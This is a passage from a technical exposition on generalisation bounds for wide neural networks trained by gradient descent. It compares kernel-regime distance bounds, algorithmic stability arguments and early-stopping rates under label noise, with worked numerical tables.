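For the linearised network there is no need for an inequality, because we already know the errors at every step. Along the unit eigenvector v_j of K, with eigenvalue λ_j, the error after s steps is −(1 − ηλ_j)^s (v_j·y). Adding up the first k steps gives a geometric series, and the moves that belong to different eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. The squared distance after k steps is therefore

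‖θ_k − θ₀‖² = Σ_j (1 − (1 − ηλ_j)^k)² (v_j·y)² / (nλ_j).

The squared factor is the spectral filter. The weights must travel far to fit a direction with a small eigenvalue, because of the division by λ_j.

The labels are y = f* + ε, and on average the squared distance is the sum of a part from f* and a part from the noise. If f* lies in the RKHS of the kernel, its part never exceeds ‖f*‖², however long training lasts. The noise part has no such ceiling. Each (v_j·ε)² averages σ², whichever direction it belongs to, so the noise contributes

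(σ²/n) Σ_j (1 − (1 − ηλ_j)^k)² / λ_j.

The filter is at most 1 and also at most λ_j t, so its square is at most λ_j t and each term of the sum is at most t. There are n terms, so pure noise contributes at most σ²t to the squared distance, whatever the eigenvalues are.

The bound is much tighter at early times if we use the sum of the eigenvalues. Bounding both factors of the filter by λ_j t makes each term at most λ_j t². The eigenvalues of the ReLU kernel sum to 1/2, so the noise contributes at most σ²t²/(2n), which is less than σ²t when t < 2n. The table compares the bounds on distance for n = 1,000 and σ = 0.5.

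| Training time t | Any network, √(t L(θ₀)) | Noise alone, σ√t | Noise alone, σt/√(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 16 | 11 |

For a 1-Lipschitz loss, the complexity term in the bound on the generalisation gap reaches 1 when the weights have travelled a distance of 22. At t = 100 the noise has barely moved the weights, and they have travelled less than half the distance that the Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows.

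### Training until every label fits

As k goes to infinity the filter tends to 1 in every direction, and the squared distance tends to Σ (v_j·y)²/(nλ_j). Write H for the kernel matrix without the factor 1/n, so that H = nK. The limit is then yᵀH⁻¹y, which is also the smallest squared RKHS norm of any function that fits all the labels. Putting this radius into the complexity R/√(2n) and doubling gives the bound that Arora and colleagues proved in 2019,

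population risk ≤ √(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n),

plus a remainder of order √(ln(n/(λ₀δ))/n), where λ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of H. It holds for any 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1 that vanishes when the prediction equals the label. The left side is the whole risk and not just the gap, because the network has fitted the training set and its empirical risk is practically zero. The proof needs a small initialisation and a width that is a high power of n and 1/λ₀, so that the real network travels almost exactly as far as the linear one.

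The quantity under the root depends only on the data, so it can be computed before training. The bound also guarantees that the network can learn some functions. If the labels are α(β·x)^p, with p equal to 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues showed that √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p|α|‖β‖^p for every n. For a linear function with ‖β‖ = 1, the main term of the bound is at most 4.2/√n, which falls to 0.1 at about 1,800 examples. Sums of such functions are also learnable. The result excludes odd powers above the first because they are absent from the kernel's power series. For unit inputs with u = x·x′, the kernel is u/4 + u·arcsin(u)/(2π), and the second term contributes only even powers.

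Arora and colleagues tested the measure on the MNIST and CIFAR images from their training-speed experiment, with 2,000 validation images for each dataset. They replaced a growing share of the training and validation labels with random ones, trained the same kind of network until the loss converged, and compared √(2 yᵀH⁻¹y/n) with the validation error. The measure was much larger for random labels than for true ones, and it closely followed the rise in error on both datasets as the share of random labels grew.

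That is good evidence that the measure correctly orders datasets that differ in the amount of label noise, but weak evidence that the bound's numerical value is informative. Randomising a share q of ±1 labels gives each label a variance of q(2 − q). For the ReLU kernel, the n eigenvalues of H add up to n/2, so their reciprocals add up to at least 2n. Noise of variance σ² therefore makes yᵀH⁻¹y at least 2σ²n on average, and the bound is then about 2σ or more. With 10% of the labels random, the bound is at least about 0.87 for a loss that cannot exceed 1, and with fully random labels it is at least about 2.

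### Noise and the smallest eigenvalue

The same calculation shows that label noise in regression gives the bound a floor of 2σ, which does not depend on n. With σ = 0.5 the bound is vacuous at every sample size, even if f* is a simple linear function that a network stopped early would learn well. The problem comes from letting k go to infinity. To interpolate, the weights must move far enough to fit the noise in every direction, including those that require the most movement. At a finite t the distance formula still gives a sensible answer.

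The proof's second weak point is its assumption that λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of H, is positive. This is a mild assumption for a fixed training set, because it holds as long as no two inputs are parallel. But Li, Lei and colleagues argue in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* that it is a strong assumption as n grows, because λ₀ then tends to zero, as Su and Yang proved in 2019. With more data, the closest inputs get closer together, and nearly identical inputs have nearly identical gradients, which makes H nearly singular.

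Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, bounded how fast this happens for two-layer ReLU networks. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the smallest eigenvalue of H lies between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. If d = 10 and the constants are near 1, the range is 0.05 to 0.2 for a thousand examples and 0.002 to 0.05 for a million. The eigenvalue stays away from zero only if the input dimension grows at least as fast as log n.

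The measure remains useful as λ₀ shrinks if the labels are clean, as the linear example shows. But the theorem's conditions become harder to meet, because the required width grows as a power of 1/λ₀ and the required training time is of order (n/λ₀) ln(n/δ). Since λ₀ is at most the average eigenvalue, 1/2, this time is well beyond t = n, where the simple √(t/n) bound is already vacuous.

### Why the rate is too slow

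Stopping early repairs the first problem, but for squared loss the resulting rate is still slower than the true one. Suppose that f* lies in the RKHS and that the predictions stay bounded, so that squared loss has a fixed Lipschitz constant. By time t, the part of f* that the network has not yet fitted adds at most ‖f*‖²/(2et) to the empirical risk. With a gap of order √(t/n), the bound on the excess risk is smallest when t is of order n^(1/3), and it then shrinks like n^(−1/3). The sharper limit on the noise shows that noise adds at most σ²/2 to the squared distance up to t = √n, so the radius stays bounded and stopping at t = √n gives an excess risk that shrinks like n^(−1/2).

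The best possible rate is n^(−1/(1+b)), which lies between n^(−1/2) and 1/n. Here b is the capacity exponent, a number between 0 and 1. The kernel's eigenvalues fall as j^(−1/b), so b is smaller when they fall faster. According to *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, the eigenvalues of the ReLU kernel on the sphere fall like j^(−d/(d−1)), so b = (d − 1)/d. With d = 10 the best rate is n^(−0.53), which hardly improves on n^(−1/2). With the smoother activation max(0, z)³ it is n^(−0.61), although f* must then belong to a smaller space of functions. The ball argument therefore loses little in the rate for ReLU networks in high dimension, but a good deal for smooth kernels.

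A sharper calculation with the same ball would not remove the 1/√n, because Lei and Xie proved a lower bound of the same order on the complexity of ReLU networks near their initialisation, for balls that are not too small. The bound on the gap is loose because the ball contains functions far from f*, and the bound covers the worst of them even though gradient descent ends up close to f*.

Localisation measures complexity only among functions whose mean squared distance from f* is at most r. This helps with squared loss because the difference between the loss of f and the loss of f* fluctuates less when f is closer to f*, with a variance proportional to r. In a model with D free directions, the fluctuation is of order √(rD/n), so a predictor whose training loss is no higher than that of f* can have an excess risk of at most that order. Setting r equal to √(rD/n) gives r = D/n, compared with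 √(D/n) from the uniform argument.

For a kernel, two constraints limit how far a function can vary along direction j. The bounded norm limits the variance to about λ_j, and closeness to f* limits it to r. The localised complexity is therefore

C(r) = √((1/n) Σ_j min(λ_j, r)),

where the λ_j are now the eigenvalues of the kernel for the whole input distribution. The achievable excess risk is, up to a constant, the smallest r for which σC(r) ≤ r. With D equal eigenvalues above r and no others, this gives σ²D/n, the familiar rate of linear regression. With eigenvalues that fall like j^(−1/b), it gives n^(−1/(1+b)).

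Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent for a time of order 1/r_n has excess risk of order r_n, where r_n is the critical value. They train the hidden layer, including biases, from a symmetric initialisation, with a step size that need not shrink as n grows. The inputs may follow any distribution with a density on a bounded set, the noise must have light tails, and f* must lie in the RKHS. The conditions no longer involve the smallest eigenvalue of H, because at time 1/r_n the network has hardly begun to fit directions with eigenvalues far below r_n.

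The real network is still not exactly a kernel predictor. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2024) studies a variant called preconditioned gradient descent and writes the trained network as a function from the RKHS plus an error of at most w at any input. The localised complexity is then taken over all such sums.

Another refinement uses the smoothness of the loss instead of localisation. In the lemma that Li and colleagues use, the gap is of order √(empirical risk) · Rad + Rad², up to logarithms and confidence terms. When the empirical risk is zero, only the Rad² term remains and the gap is of order R²/n. This suits their setting, where a network can separate the classes perfectly. It does not improve the rate for noisy regression, because at any sensible stopping time the empirical risk is still close to σ² and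 the first term is of order σR/√n.

The newest regression results mostly compare the network directly with a kernel method rather than bounding the gap. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the difference between a deep network with smooth activations and gradient descent on its kernel, then uses the known excess risk of the kernel method. The rate is n^(−2r/(2r+b)) up to logarithms, where r is now the source exponent, which measures how smooth f* is relative to the kernel. At r = 1/2 this equals the localisation rate n^(−1/(1+b)). The width only needs to grow as a power of n and d. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes to earlier work the same rate for two-layer networks with smooth activations, both for gradient descent and for a single pass of stochastic gradient descent,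 which uses each example once.

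## How does sensitivity to single training examples bound the gap?

A proof by algorithmic stability compares two runs of gradient descent on training sets that differ in one example, so it does not need to confine the weights to a ball around their initial values. If changing one example hardly changes the trained network, the network cannot have reached a low training error by memorising examples, so its error on new data must be close to its training error.

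### Swapping one example

Bousquet and Elisseeff turned this idea into generalisation bounds in 2002. Let S be a training set with examples z_1, …, z_n, and let θ(S) be the weights that training on S produces. Let S^(i) be S with z_i replaced by z̃_i, a fresh example from the same distribution. Let ℓ(θ, z) be the loss on example z of the network with weights θ.

The weights θ(S) do not depend on z̃_i, so the expected value of ℓ(θ(S), z̃_i) is the expected population risk. The weights θ(S^(i)) do depend on z̃_i, in exactly the way that θ(S) depends on z_i. The expected value of ℓ(θ(S^(i)), z̃_i) therefore equals that of ℓ(θ(S), z_i), and its average over i is the expected empirical risk. Subtracting gives

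expected gap = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(θ(S), z̃_i) − ℓ(θ(S^(i)), z̃_i)].

This identity holds for any learning method. Suppose a method ignores the inputs and predicts the average of the n training labels, which have variance σ². Its mean squared error is σ²(1 + 1/n) on a new label and σ²(1 − 1/n) on a training label. The gap is 2σ²/n, or 0.0005 for σ² = 0.25 and n = 1,000. At the other extreme, a method could memorise the training labels and predict 0 for any input it has not seen. Its loss on z̃_i is the squared label before the swap and 0 after it, so the gap is the mean square of the labels.

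For networks it is easier to follow the weights than the losses. Let ε² be the average over i of E‖θ(S) − θ(S^(i))‖². A method with small ε has what Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, call on-average model stability. Suppose that the gradient of the loss on any one example changes at most ρ times as much as the weights do. Then

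expected gap ≤ ε √(2ρ E[L]) + ρε²/2,

where L is the training loss at the end of training and the gap includes the same factor of ½ as L. The original notion of Bousquet and Elisseeff takes the worst swap on the worst training set. Averaging is less demanding, and it lets a low training loss tighten the bound.

### Two runs of gradient descent

Run gradient descent twice from the same initial weights, once on S and once on S^(i), and call the weights after k steps θ_k and θ′_k. The two training sets share n − 1 examples. If g is the gradient of the part of the training loss that comes from the shared examples, one step gives

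θ_(k+1) − θ′_(k+1) = [θ_k − θ′_k − η(g(θ_k) − g(θ′_k))] − (η/n)(∇ℓ(θ_k, z_i) − ∇ℓ(θ′_k, z̃_i)).

The last term comes from the swapped example, which has weight 1/n in the training loss. If no gradient is longer than G, this term adds at most 2Gη/n to the distance between the runs at each step. The bracket is the result of one step on the same loss from two different points. If that loss is convex and η is small enough, the step never moves the points further apart. After k steps the runs are at most 2Gt/n apart, where t = kη. Since the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, the gap is at most 2G²t/n. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved a bound of this form for stochastic gradient descent in 2016.

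The bound grows like t/n, whereas the ball argument with the general distance bound gave √(t/n). For n = 1,000 and t = 100, these are 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

The squared loss has no fixed gradient bound G, because its gradient is proportional to the prediction error. Richards and Kuzborskij therefore keep the errors in the calculation and show that ε is at most of order t/n times the square root of the average training loss up to time t. Substituting this into the inequality for the gap gives one term of order t/n and another of order (t/n)², each multiplied by the average training loss.

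### A loss that is nearly convex

The training loss of a network is not convex in its weights. If we know only that gradients change at most ρ times as fast as the weights, then each step of size η can multiply the distance between two runs whose training sets differ in one example by 1 + ηρ. Over training time t, these factors can compound to e^(ρt), which is about 22,000 for ρ = 1 and t = 10.

The older remedy was to shrink the step size in proportion to 1/k. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that the step sizes then add up to only about log k, which keeps the amplification to a power of k. But a million steps of size 1/k add up to a training time of about 14. According to Richards and Kuzborskij, this is too short for the known convergence rates to guarantee a useful fall in the training loss.

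Another approach assumes gradient domination, meaning that the squared length of the gradient is at least 2μ times the difference between the loss and its minimum. The gap is then of order ρ/(μn). For wide networks, however, ρ/μ depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix and grows like n/d, which cancels the factor 1/n.

In *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses* (2021), Richards and Rabbat showed that the amplification depends on how negative the curvature of the loss can be, and that the scaling of a two-layer network controls this. The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the loss on one example is

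∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y) ∇²f.

The first part has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix ∇²f is block-diagonal, with one block per neuron, because the output is a sum over neurons and the output weights stay fixed. The block of neuron m is M^(−1/2) a_m σ″(b_m·x) x xᵀ. For inputs of length at most 1, output weights of ±1 and |σ″| ≤ B, its eigenvalues lie between −B M^(−1/2) and B M^(−1/2). The eigenvalues of ∇²f are those of its blocks, so they lie in the same range. The curvature of the training loss is therefore never below −B M^(−1/2) times the average absolute error. With 10,000 neurons, errors of size 1 and B = 1, this lower bound is −0.01.

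With this curvature, training for time t multiplies the distance between the runs by at most about e^(0.01t), or 2.7 at t = 100. If the errors stayed near 1, a width M of order t² would keep this factor bounded. But the proof uses the curvature at every point on the line between the two runs, where the errors can be larger. Richards and Kuzborskij bound the length of that line by the sum of the distances the two runs have moved from the start, each of order √t. The most negative curvature is then of order √(t/M), and the factor stays bounded if t√(t/M) is at most a constant, which requires a width of order t³.

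They also checked near-convexity in a small simulation, training a sigmoid network for 10,000 steps of size 1 on inputs spread over a sphere, with labels computed by a single sigmoid neuron. For a convex loss, the difference between the gradients at two weight settings always has a non-negative inner product with the difference between the weights, and this was almost true of the network.

### The bound of Richards and Kuzborskij

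Near-convexity also limits the training loss. If the loss L is convex and the step size η is small, step s reduces the squared distance to any fixed weights u by at least 2η(L(θ_{s+1}) − L(u)). The total reduction cannot exceed the initial squared distance, so the average training loss up to time t exceeds L(u) by at most ‖u − θ_0‖²/(2t). For the network, negative curvature adds an error of order t^(3/2)/√M, which is at most order 1/t when the width M is of order t⁵.

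Combining the two arguments, Richards and Kuzborskij proved in 2021 that for a width of order t⁵ or more,

expected gap ≤ C (t/n)(1 + t/n) · E min_u [L(u) + c‖u − θ_0‖²/t],

where C and c do not depend on n, t or M. The minimum runs over all weights u and is a ridge problem for the network itself, with a penalty of order 1/t on the distance from the start. The bound holds for any initial weights, with the expectation taken over the training set. The expected population risk is at most 1 + C(t/n)(1 + t/n) times the same minimum.

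Suppose the labels are noiseless and a network at distance D from initialisation fits them all. The minimum is then of order D²/t, and for t ≤ n the bound on the gap is of order D²/n, which does not depend on the training time. The bound on the population risk is of order D²/t, so it keeps improving until t reaches n.

The bound of Arora and colleagues follows from choosing u to be the weights closest to the initial weights at which the linearised network fits every label. The squared distance from the initial weights to u is about yᵀH⁻¹y when the initial output is small, and the training loss at u is nearly zero when the network is wide enough. The population risk at t = n is therefore of order yᵀH⁻¹y/n. Their bound has the square root of this quantity because it is for losses such as the absolute error. The mean absolute error is at most the root of the mean squared error, so the two results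 agree up to constants.

The minimum over u is at most the value at this choice, so the new bound is at least as good up to constants. It is better if the real network can fit the labels by moving its weights less than its linearisation must. However, the recovered result holds only on average, not with high probability, and it needs a smooth activation. To replace the finite network's kernel by its infinite-width limit, Richards and Kuzborskij also assume that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above a constant. This assumption fails as n grows with d fixed.

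### Adding label noise

Now let the labels contain noise of variance σ², and suppose that a network at distance D from the start computes f* exactly. Its weights do not depend on the training set, so its expected training loss is just the noise level. Using it as u, and ignoring constants, gives for t ≤ n

population risk ≤ (1 + t/n)(σ² + D²/t).

Multiplying out and subtracting σ² leaves an excess risk of order σ²t/n + D²/t. With t = n^α this is

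σ² n^(α−1) + D² n^(−α).

The table evaluates it for n = 10,000 and σ = D = 1.

| α | Training time t | Noise term | Distance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

In general the sum is smallest at t = (D/σ)√n, where it equals 2σD/√n. Stopping ten times earlier than this increases the sum as much as stopping ten times later. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, both terms vanish as n grows, provided D stays fixed. Gradient descent with early stopping is then consistent, meaning its excess risk tends to zero. The result does not require a kernel, but it assumes that a good network exists at a distance that does not grow with n.

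In Richards and Kuzborskij's gap theorem, the constant in front of t/n is about 640 for inputs of length at most 1 and an activation with slope at most 1, such as tanh. At n = 10,000 and t = 100, the bound on the gap is 6.5 times the average training loss. With t = √n, the bound falls below the average training loss only when n exceeds about 410,000.

### A narrower network and stochastic gradients

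Lei and colleagues weakened the width condition from t⁵ to t³ with better estimates of two distances. Richards and Kuzborskij bounded the distance between the two runs by √t, without using the fact that the runs share all but one example. Lei and colleagues use it to show that the runs stay within order t^(3/2)/n of each other. For n = 10,000 and t = 100, this replaces 10 with 0.1. The width needed for the gap bound falls from order t³ to order t⁵/n² + t², here from a million neurons to about ten thousand. The constant in front of t/n also improves, to about 19 for tanh, so at the same n and t the gap is at most about 0.2 times the average training loss.

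The other distance, between the trained network and the comparison weights u, could grow like √t in the earlier proof. Lei and colleagues show that its average square stays bounded if t is at most of order √n and a good network lies near initialisation. This reduces the width needed for the training-loss bound, and so for the excess-risk bound, to order t³. The estimate is an average, and individual problems can behave differently over practical training times. In the experiments of *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, with widths from 64 to 512, the squared distance from initialisation grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps after a short initial phase.

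Any such condition also limits training time. Ignoring constants, a network with 10,000 neurons satisfies the t⁵ condition up to about t = 6 and the t³ condition up to about t = 22.

Lei and colleagues also allow for targets that no network near the start can match. They assume that the minimum of the population risk plus λ times the squared distance from the start exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most order λ^s, with s between 0 and 1. A good network at a fixed distance corresponds to s = 1. Stopping at t = n^(1/(1+s)) gives an excess risk of order n^(−s/(1+s)). For s = 1, the stopping time is √n and the rate is n^(−1/2), as in the table. For n = 10,000, lowering s from 1 to 1/2 raises the stopping time to about 460 and the excess risk to about 0.05. If some network has zero population risk, training until t = n gives the rate n^(−s), which is 1/n for s = 1.

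The same rates hold for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example per step. This was new, because the earlier proof relies on the training loss falling at every step, and a step on a single example can raise the loss on the others. The proof also uses the curvature of the loss on each example instead of the curvature of the average loss. For s = 1 and noisy labels, gradient descent takes about √n steps of constant size, each with n gradients, while the stochastic version takes about n steps of size 1/√n, each with one gradient. With 10,000 examples, gradient descent computes about a million gradients and the stochastic version about ten thousand, for the same training time t = 100. The stochastic guarantee covers the average risk over all steps, not the risk of the final network.

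The analysis assumes that the expected population risk never falls below that of the best distance-penalised network during training, which is hard to check. Lei and colleagues reply that if the risk does fall below that level, training has already passed through a network that is good enough. *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) removes the assumption for gradient descent and extends the theory to three-layer networks. It also replaces the output factor M^(−1/2) with M^(−c), where c can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1 and a larger c reduces the width required.

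At c = 1, the mean-field scaling, wide networks can leave the kernel regime and learn features, but the theorem covers few such networks. At this scaling, the n^(−1/2) rate requires the best network's weights to have a total length below about M^(1/3), which is 22 for M = 10,000 neurons. If each neuron's weight vector has length 1, the total length is √M, or 100.

### ReLU networks

All of these theorems need an activation with a bounded second derivative, which the ReLU lacks because its slope jumps at zero. If b_m·x is 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in the other, the neuron has slope 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Its gradients then differ by M^(−1/2) times the prediction error, however close the weights are, so no finite ρ is large enough. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) constructs an explicit counterexample of this kind and proposes a weaker condition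 in terms of generalised derivatives, but it does not give a risk bound.

Ma and colleagues prove stability bounds for some ReLU networks, in classification with stochastic gradient descent. Their proof uses homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^H for some fixed H. The sign of the output then depends only on the direction of the weights. Each step turns the weights by an amount that depends on the step size times their length to the power H − 2. For H = 3, with the loss used in the proof, the weights shrink during training, so step sizes of order 1/√k turn them only as much as step sizes of order 1/k would at a fixed length. But a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained has H = 2, for which their condition again requires step sizes of order 1/k. They also assume that the training loss stays above half the lowest attainable risk,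 which rules out fitting the noise.

A network can be stable without early stopping. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks that fit all the training data with the smallest possible weights. Such a network is stable if it contains a stable sub-network followed by a low-rank weight matrix, but it may not be stable if that matrix is not low-rank. These conditions apply to the final network and do not involve training time.

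*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* reports that earlier stability analyses of regression covered only smooth activations. For regression with ReLU networks, it instead proves optimal rates by comparing the network with kernel gradient descent.

### Averages and slow rates

Richards and Kuzborskij and Lei and colleagues bound the average excess risk over training sets, but a user trains on only one. Since the excess risk is never negative, Markov's inequality shows that if its average is 0.02, it exceeds 0.2 for at most 10% of training sets. For 99.9% certainty, the same inequality gives a bound of 20, which is useless. Uniform stability, which limits the effect of swapping any one example in the worst case, does give nearly optimal high-probability bounds, but the proofs for networks rely on averaging over the swapped examples. Richards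 and Kuzborskij leave open whether their result extends to high-probability bounds.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) gives excess-risk bounds for stable methods in which the failure probability δ enters only through powers of log(1/δ). The bounds assume that the population risk satisfies gradient domination, and they divide by the gradient-domination constant μ. For the linearised network, μ is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on the input distribution. This eigenvalue tends to zero in the infinite-width limit, so the bounds do not carry over directly to very wide networks.

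The rate n^(−1/2) is also slower than necessary. Noise adds about σ²/n to the excess risk for each kernel direction that training has fitted. The corresponding term in the stability bound is σ²t/n, as if training had fitted t directions by time t. With capacity exponent b, the number of fitted directions grows no faster than t^b, so the bound's rate is tight only in the worst case, b = 1. For tanh, which these theorems cover, and inputs on a sphere, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of j, so b can be as close to 0 as we like. If f* lies in the RKHS, the best rate is then close to 1/n. For 10,000 examples, that means 0.0001 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

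*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* obtains the faster rates by comparing the network with a kernel method. This comparison includes a stability argument in which the kernel changes instead of a training example. If two kernels differ by at most κ at every pair of inputs, gradient descent with each gives predictions that differ by at most order t²κ. The kernel of a network of width M differs from its infinite-width limit by about M^(−1/2), so the squared error from using a finite network is of order t⁴/M, up to factors that depend on depth, input dimension and logarithms.

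## When should training stop if the labels are noisy?

In the kernel regime, an explicit formula gives a network's predictions at each training time, so its risk can be computed directly. This avoids having to bound the risk through how far the weights move or the effect of replacing one training example. The risk is the sum of a part that falls with training and a part that rises, and the best stopping time minimises that sum.

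### The exact error at the training inputs

After k steps the linearised network's errors on the labels are −(I − ηK)^k y, so its predictions at the training inputs are (I − (I − ηK)^k) y. The labels are y = f* + ε, where f* here stands for the vector of its values at the n training inputs. Subtracting f* from the predictions leaves

−(I − ηK)^k f* + (I − (I − ηK)^k) ε.

The term with f* is signal that training has not yet fitted, and the term with ε is noise that it has fitted. Averaging over the noise removes the cross term. Along the unit eigenvectors v_j of K, with eigenvalues λ_j, the mean squared distance from f* at the training inputs is therefore

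(1/n) Σ_j (1 − ηλ_j)^(2k) (v_j·f*)² + (σ²/n) Σ_j (1 − (1 − ηλ_j)^k)².

The first sum is the squared bias, or bias for short, and the second is the variance. If every ηλ_j is below 1, the bias can only fall as k grows and the variance can only rise.

A direction that training leaves alone costs (v_j·f*)²/n, and one that it fits completely costs σ²/n. If a direction could have its own stopping time, the best one for small steps would satisfy

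λ_j t = ln(1 + (v_j·f*)²/σ²).

This gives t = 46 for a direction with λ = 0.1 whose squared signal is 99 times the noise variance, t = 693 for a direction with λ = 0.001 whose squared signal equals the noise variance, and t = 0 for a direction with no signal. But all directions train for the same length of time, so the stopping time for the whole network is a compromise.

### From the training inputs to new inputs

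Analysing the risk on fresh inputs requires functions instead of vectors. The kernel maps a function g to another function, whose value at x is the average of K(x, X) g(X) over random inputs X. The eigenfunctions e_j of this map are the population counterparts of the eigenvectors, and from here on λ_j denotes their eigenvalues. Nguyen and Mücke describe a regression problem by two numbers, one for the target and one for the kernel.

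The source exponent r measures how smooth f* is relative to the kernel. It requires that

f* = Σ_j λ_j^r h_j e_j, with Σ_j h_j² ≤ R².

A larger r requires f* to have smaller coefficients on the eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which gradient descent fits last. When r = 1/2, f* lies in the RKHS and has norm at most R, but when r is smaller, f* may lie outside the RKHS.

At time t, training has left a fraction e^(−λt) of the signal along each eigenfunction unfitted, so the bias is

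Σ_j e^(−2λ_j t) λ_j^(2r) h_j² ≤ R² (r/(et))^(2r).

The inequality holds because λ^(2r) e^(−2λt) is largest at λ = r/t. The bias therefore falls at least as fast as t^(−2r).

The capacity exponent b measures how quickly training starts to fit new directions. The effective dimension at time t is the sum of λ_j/(λ_j + 1/t). A direction contributes nearly 1 to this sum if its eigenvalue is far above 1/t and nearly 0 if it is far below. The exponent b is a number for which the sum grows no faster than t^b. If the eigenvalues fall like j^(−1/b), about t^b of them exceed 1/t. Since the eigenvalues of a bounded kernel have a finite sum, b = 1 always works. The variance is at most 1.21σ²/n times the effective dimension, because (1 − e^(−x))² is never more than about 1.21 times x/(1 + x), so the variance is at most of order σ²t^b/n.

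Ignoring constants, the excess risk at time t is then at most

R² t^(−2r) + σ² t^b/n.

Extending the analysis from the kernel matrix to the whole input distribution limits the training time t. A sample of n inputs determines only the kernel directions with eigenvalues well above 1/n, so t has to stay well below n. Nguyen and Mücke assume 2r + b > 1, which guarantees that the stopping time they recommend is well below n. They also need a wide network, because finite width adds an error that shrinks as the width grows.

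### Where the curve is lowest

The two terms are equal, up to constants, at

t = (R²n/σ²)^(1/(2r+b)),

which is of order n^(1/(2r+b)). The squared error there is of order n^(−2r/(2r+b)). Nguyen and Mücke proved this for two-layer networks with smooth activations. They state the unsquared distance from f*, so their exponent is half as large. The failure probability δ enters their bound only through a power of log(1/δ), whereas the stability bounds hold only on average over training sets.

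The formula gives a later stopping time when the noise is weaker and an earlier one when the target is smoother. With n = 10,000, b = 2/3 and R = σ = 1, t is about 2,700 for r = 1/4, 250 for r = 1/2 and 32 for r = 1. A smooth target has most of its signal in directions that training fits early, so training longer helps little.

The table compares this curve with the bounds from the previous two sections, for r = 1/2, b = 2/3 and n = 10,000. All three have the same bias, 1/t, but different noise terms. The values ignore constants.

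| Training time t | Kernel calculation, 1/t + t^(2/3)/n | Stability, 1/t + t/n | Ball around the initial weights, 1/t + √(t/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.132 |
| 30 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| 250 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.162 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.101 | 0.317 |
| 10,000 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Someone who trusted the √(t/n) curve would stop at about t = 30, where the error in the kernel calculation is four times its minimum. The stability curve is the kernel calculation with b = 1.

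The kernel curve is also flat near its minimum. Stopping four times too late, at t = 1,000, raises the error from 0.008 to 0.011, and stopping four times too early raises it to 0.018. In general, stopping c times too early multiplies the bias by c^(2r), and stopping c times too late multiplies the variance by at most c^b. Since b is at most 1, and 2r is at least 1 whenever f* lies in the RKHS, stopping late then does less harm than stopping early by the same factor. The t^b formula for the variance applies only while t is well below n, so this comparison doesn't cover training until the network fits every label.

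### What it means for the rate to be optimal

Nguyen and Mücke call their rate minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Minimax optimality concerns the worst case over a class of problems, here all targets with given r and R, on a kernel whose eigenvalues fall like j^(−1/b). Any method that learns a predictor from n noisy examples, even one that knows r and b, has an error of order n^(−2r/(2r+b)) or more on some target in this class.

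About t^b directions have eigenvalues near 1/t. Even a perfect estimator can measure the coefficient of f* along each direction only with an error variance of about σ²/n, so it cannot tell whether a squared coefficient of that size is present. A target could have that much undetectable signal in each of the t^b directions, for a total of σ²t^b/n. The source condition limits the total signal in these directions to about R²t^(−2r). The two totals are about equal at the stopping time above, so the undetectable signal is largest there. With n = 10,000, r = 1/2, b = 2/3 and σ = 1, a target can have an undetectable signal of 0.0001 in each of about 40 directions, or 0.004 in total.

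This optimality is over the class of all functions that are smooth in the kernel's sense. A method that exploits some other structure could do better on the functions that have it. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD*, cite earlier proofs of much faster rates for targets with a hierarchical structure. A network that stays in the kernel regime cannot adapt its features to such structure.

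### ReLU networks on the sphere

For inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. Harmonics of higher degree oscillate faster. There are about k^(d−2) harmonics of degree k, and they share one eigenvalue. For the ReLU kernel without biases, that eigenvalue is of order k^(−d) for even k and zero for odd k above 1. The nonzero eigenvalues therefore exceed 1/t up to degree about t^(1/d). There are about t^((d−1)/d) harmonics up to that degree, so b = (d − 1)/d.

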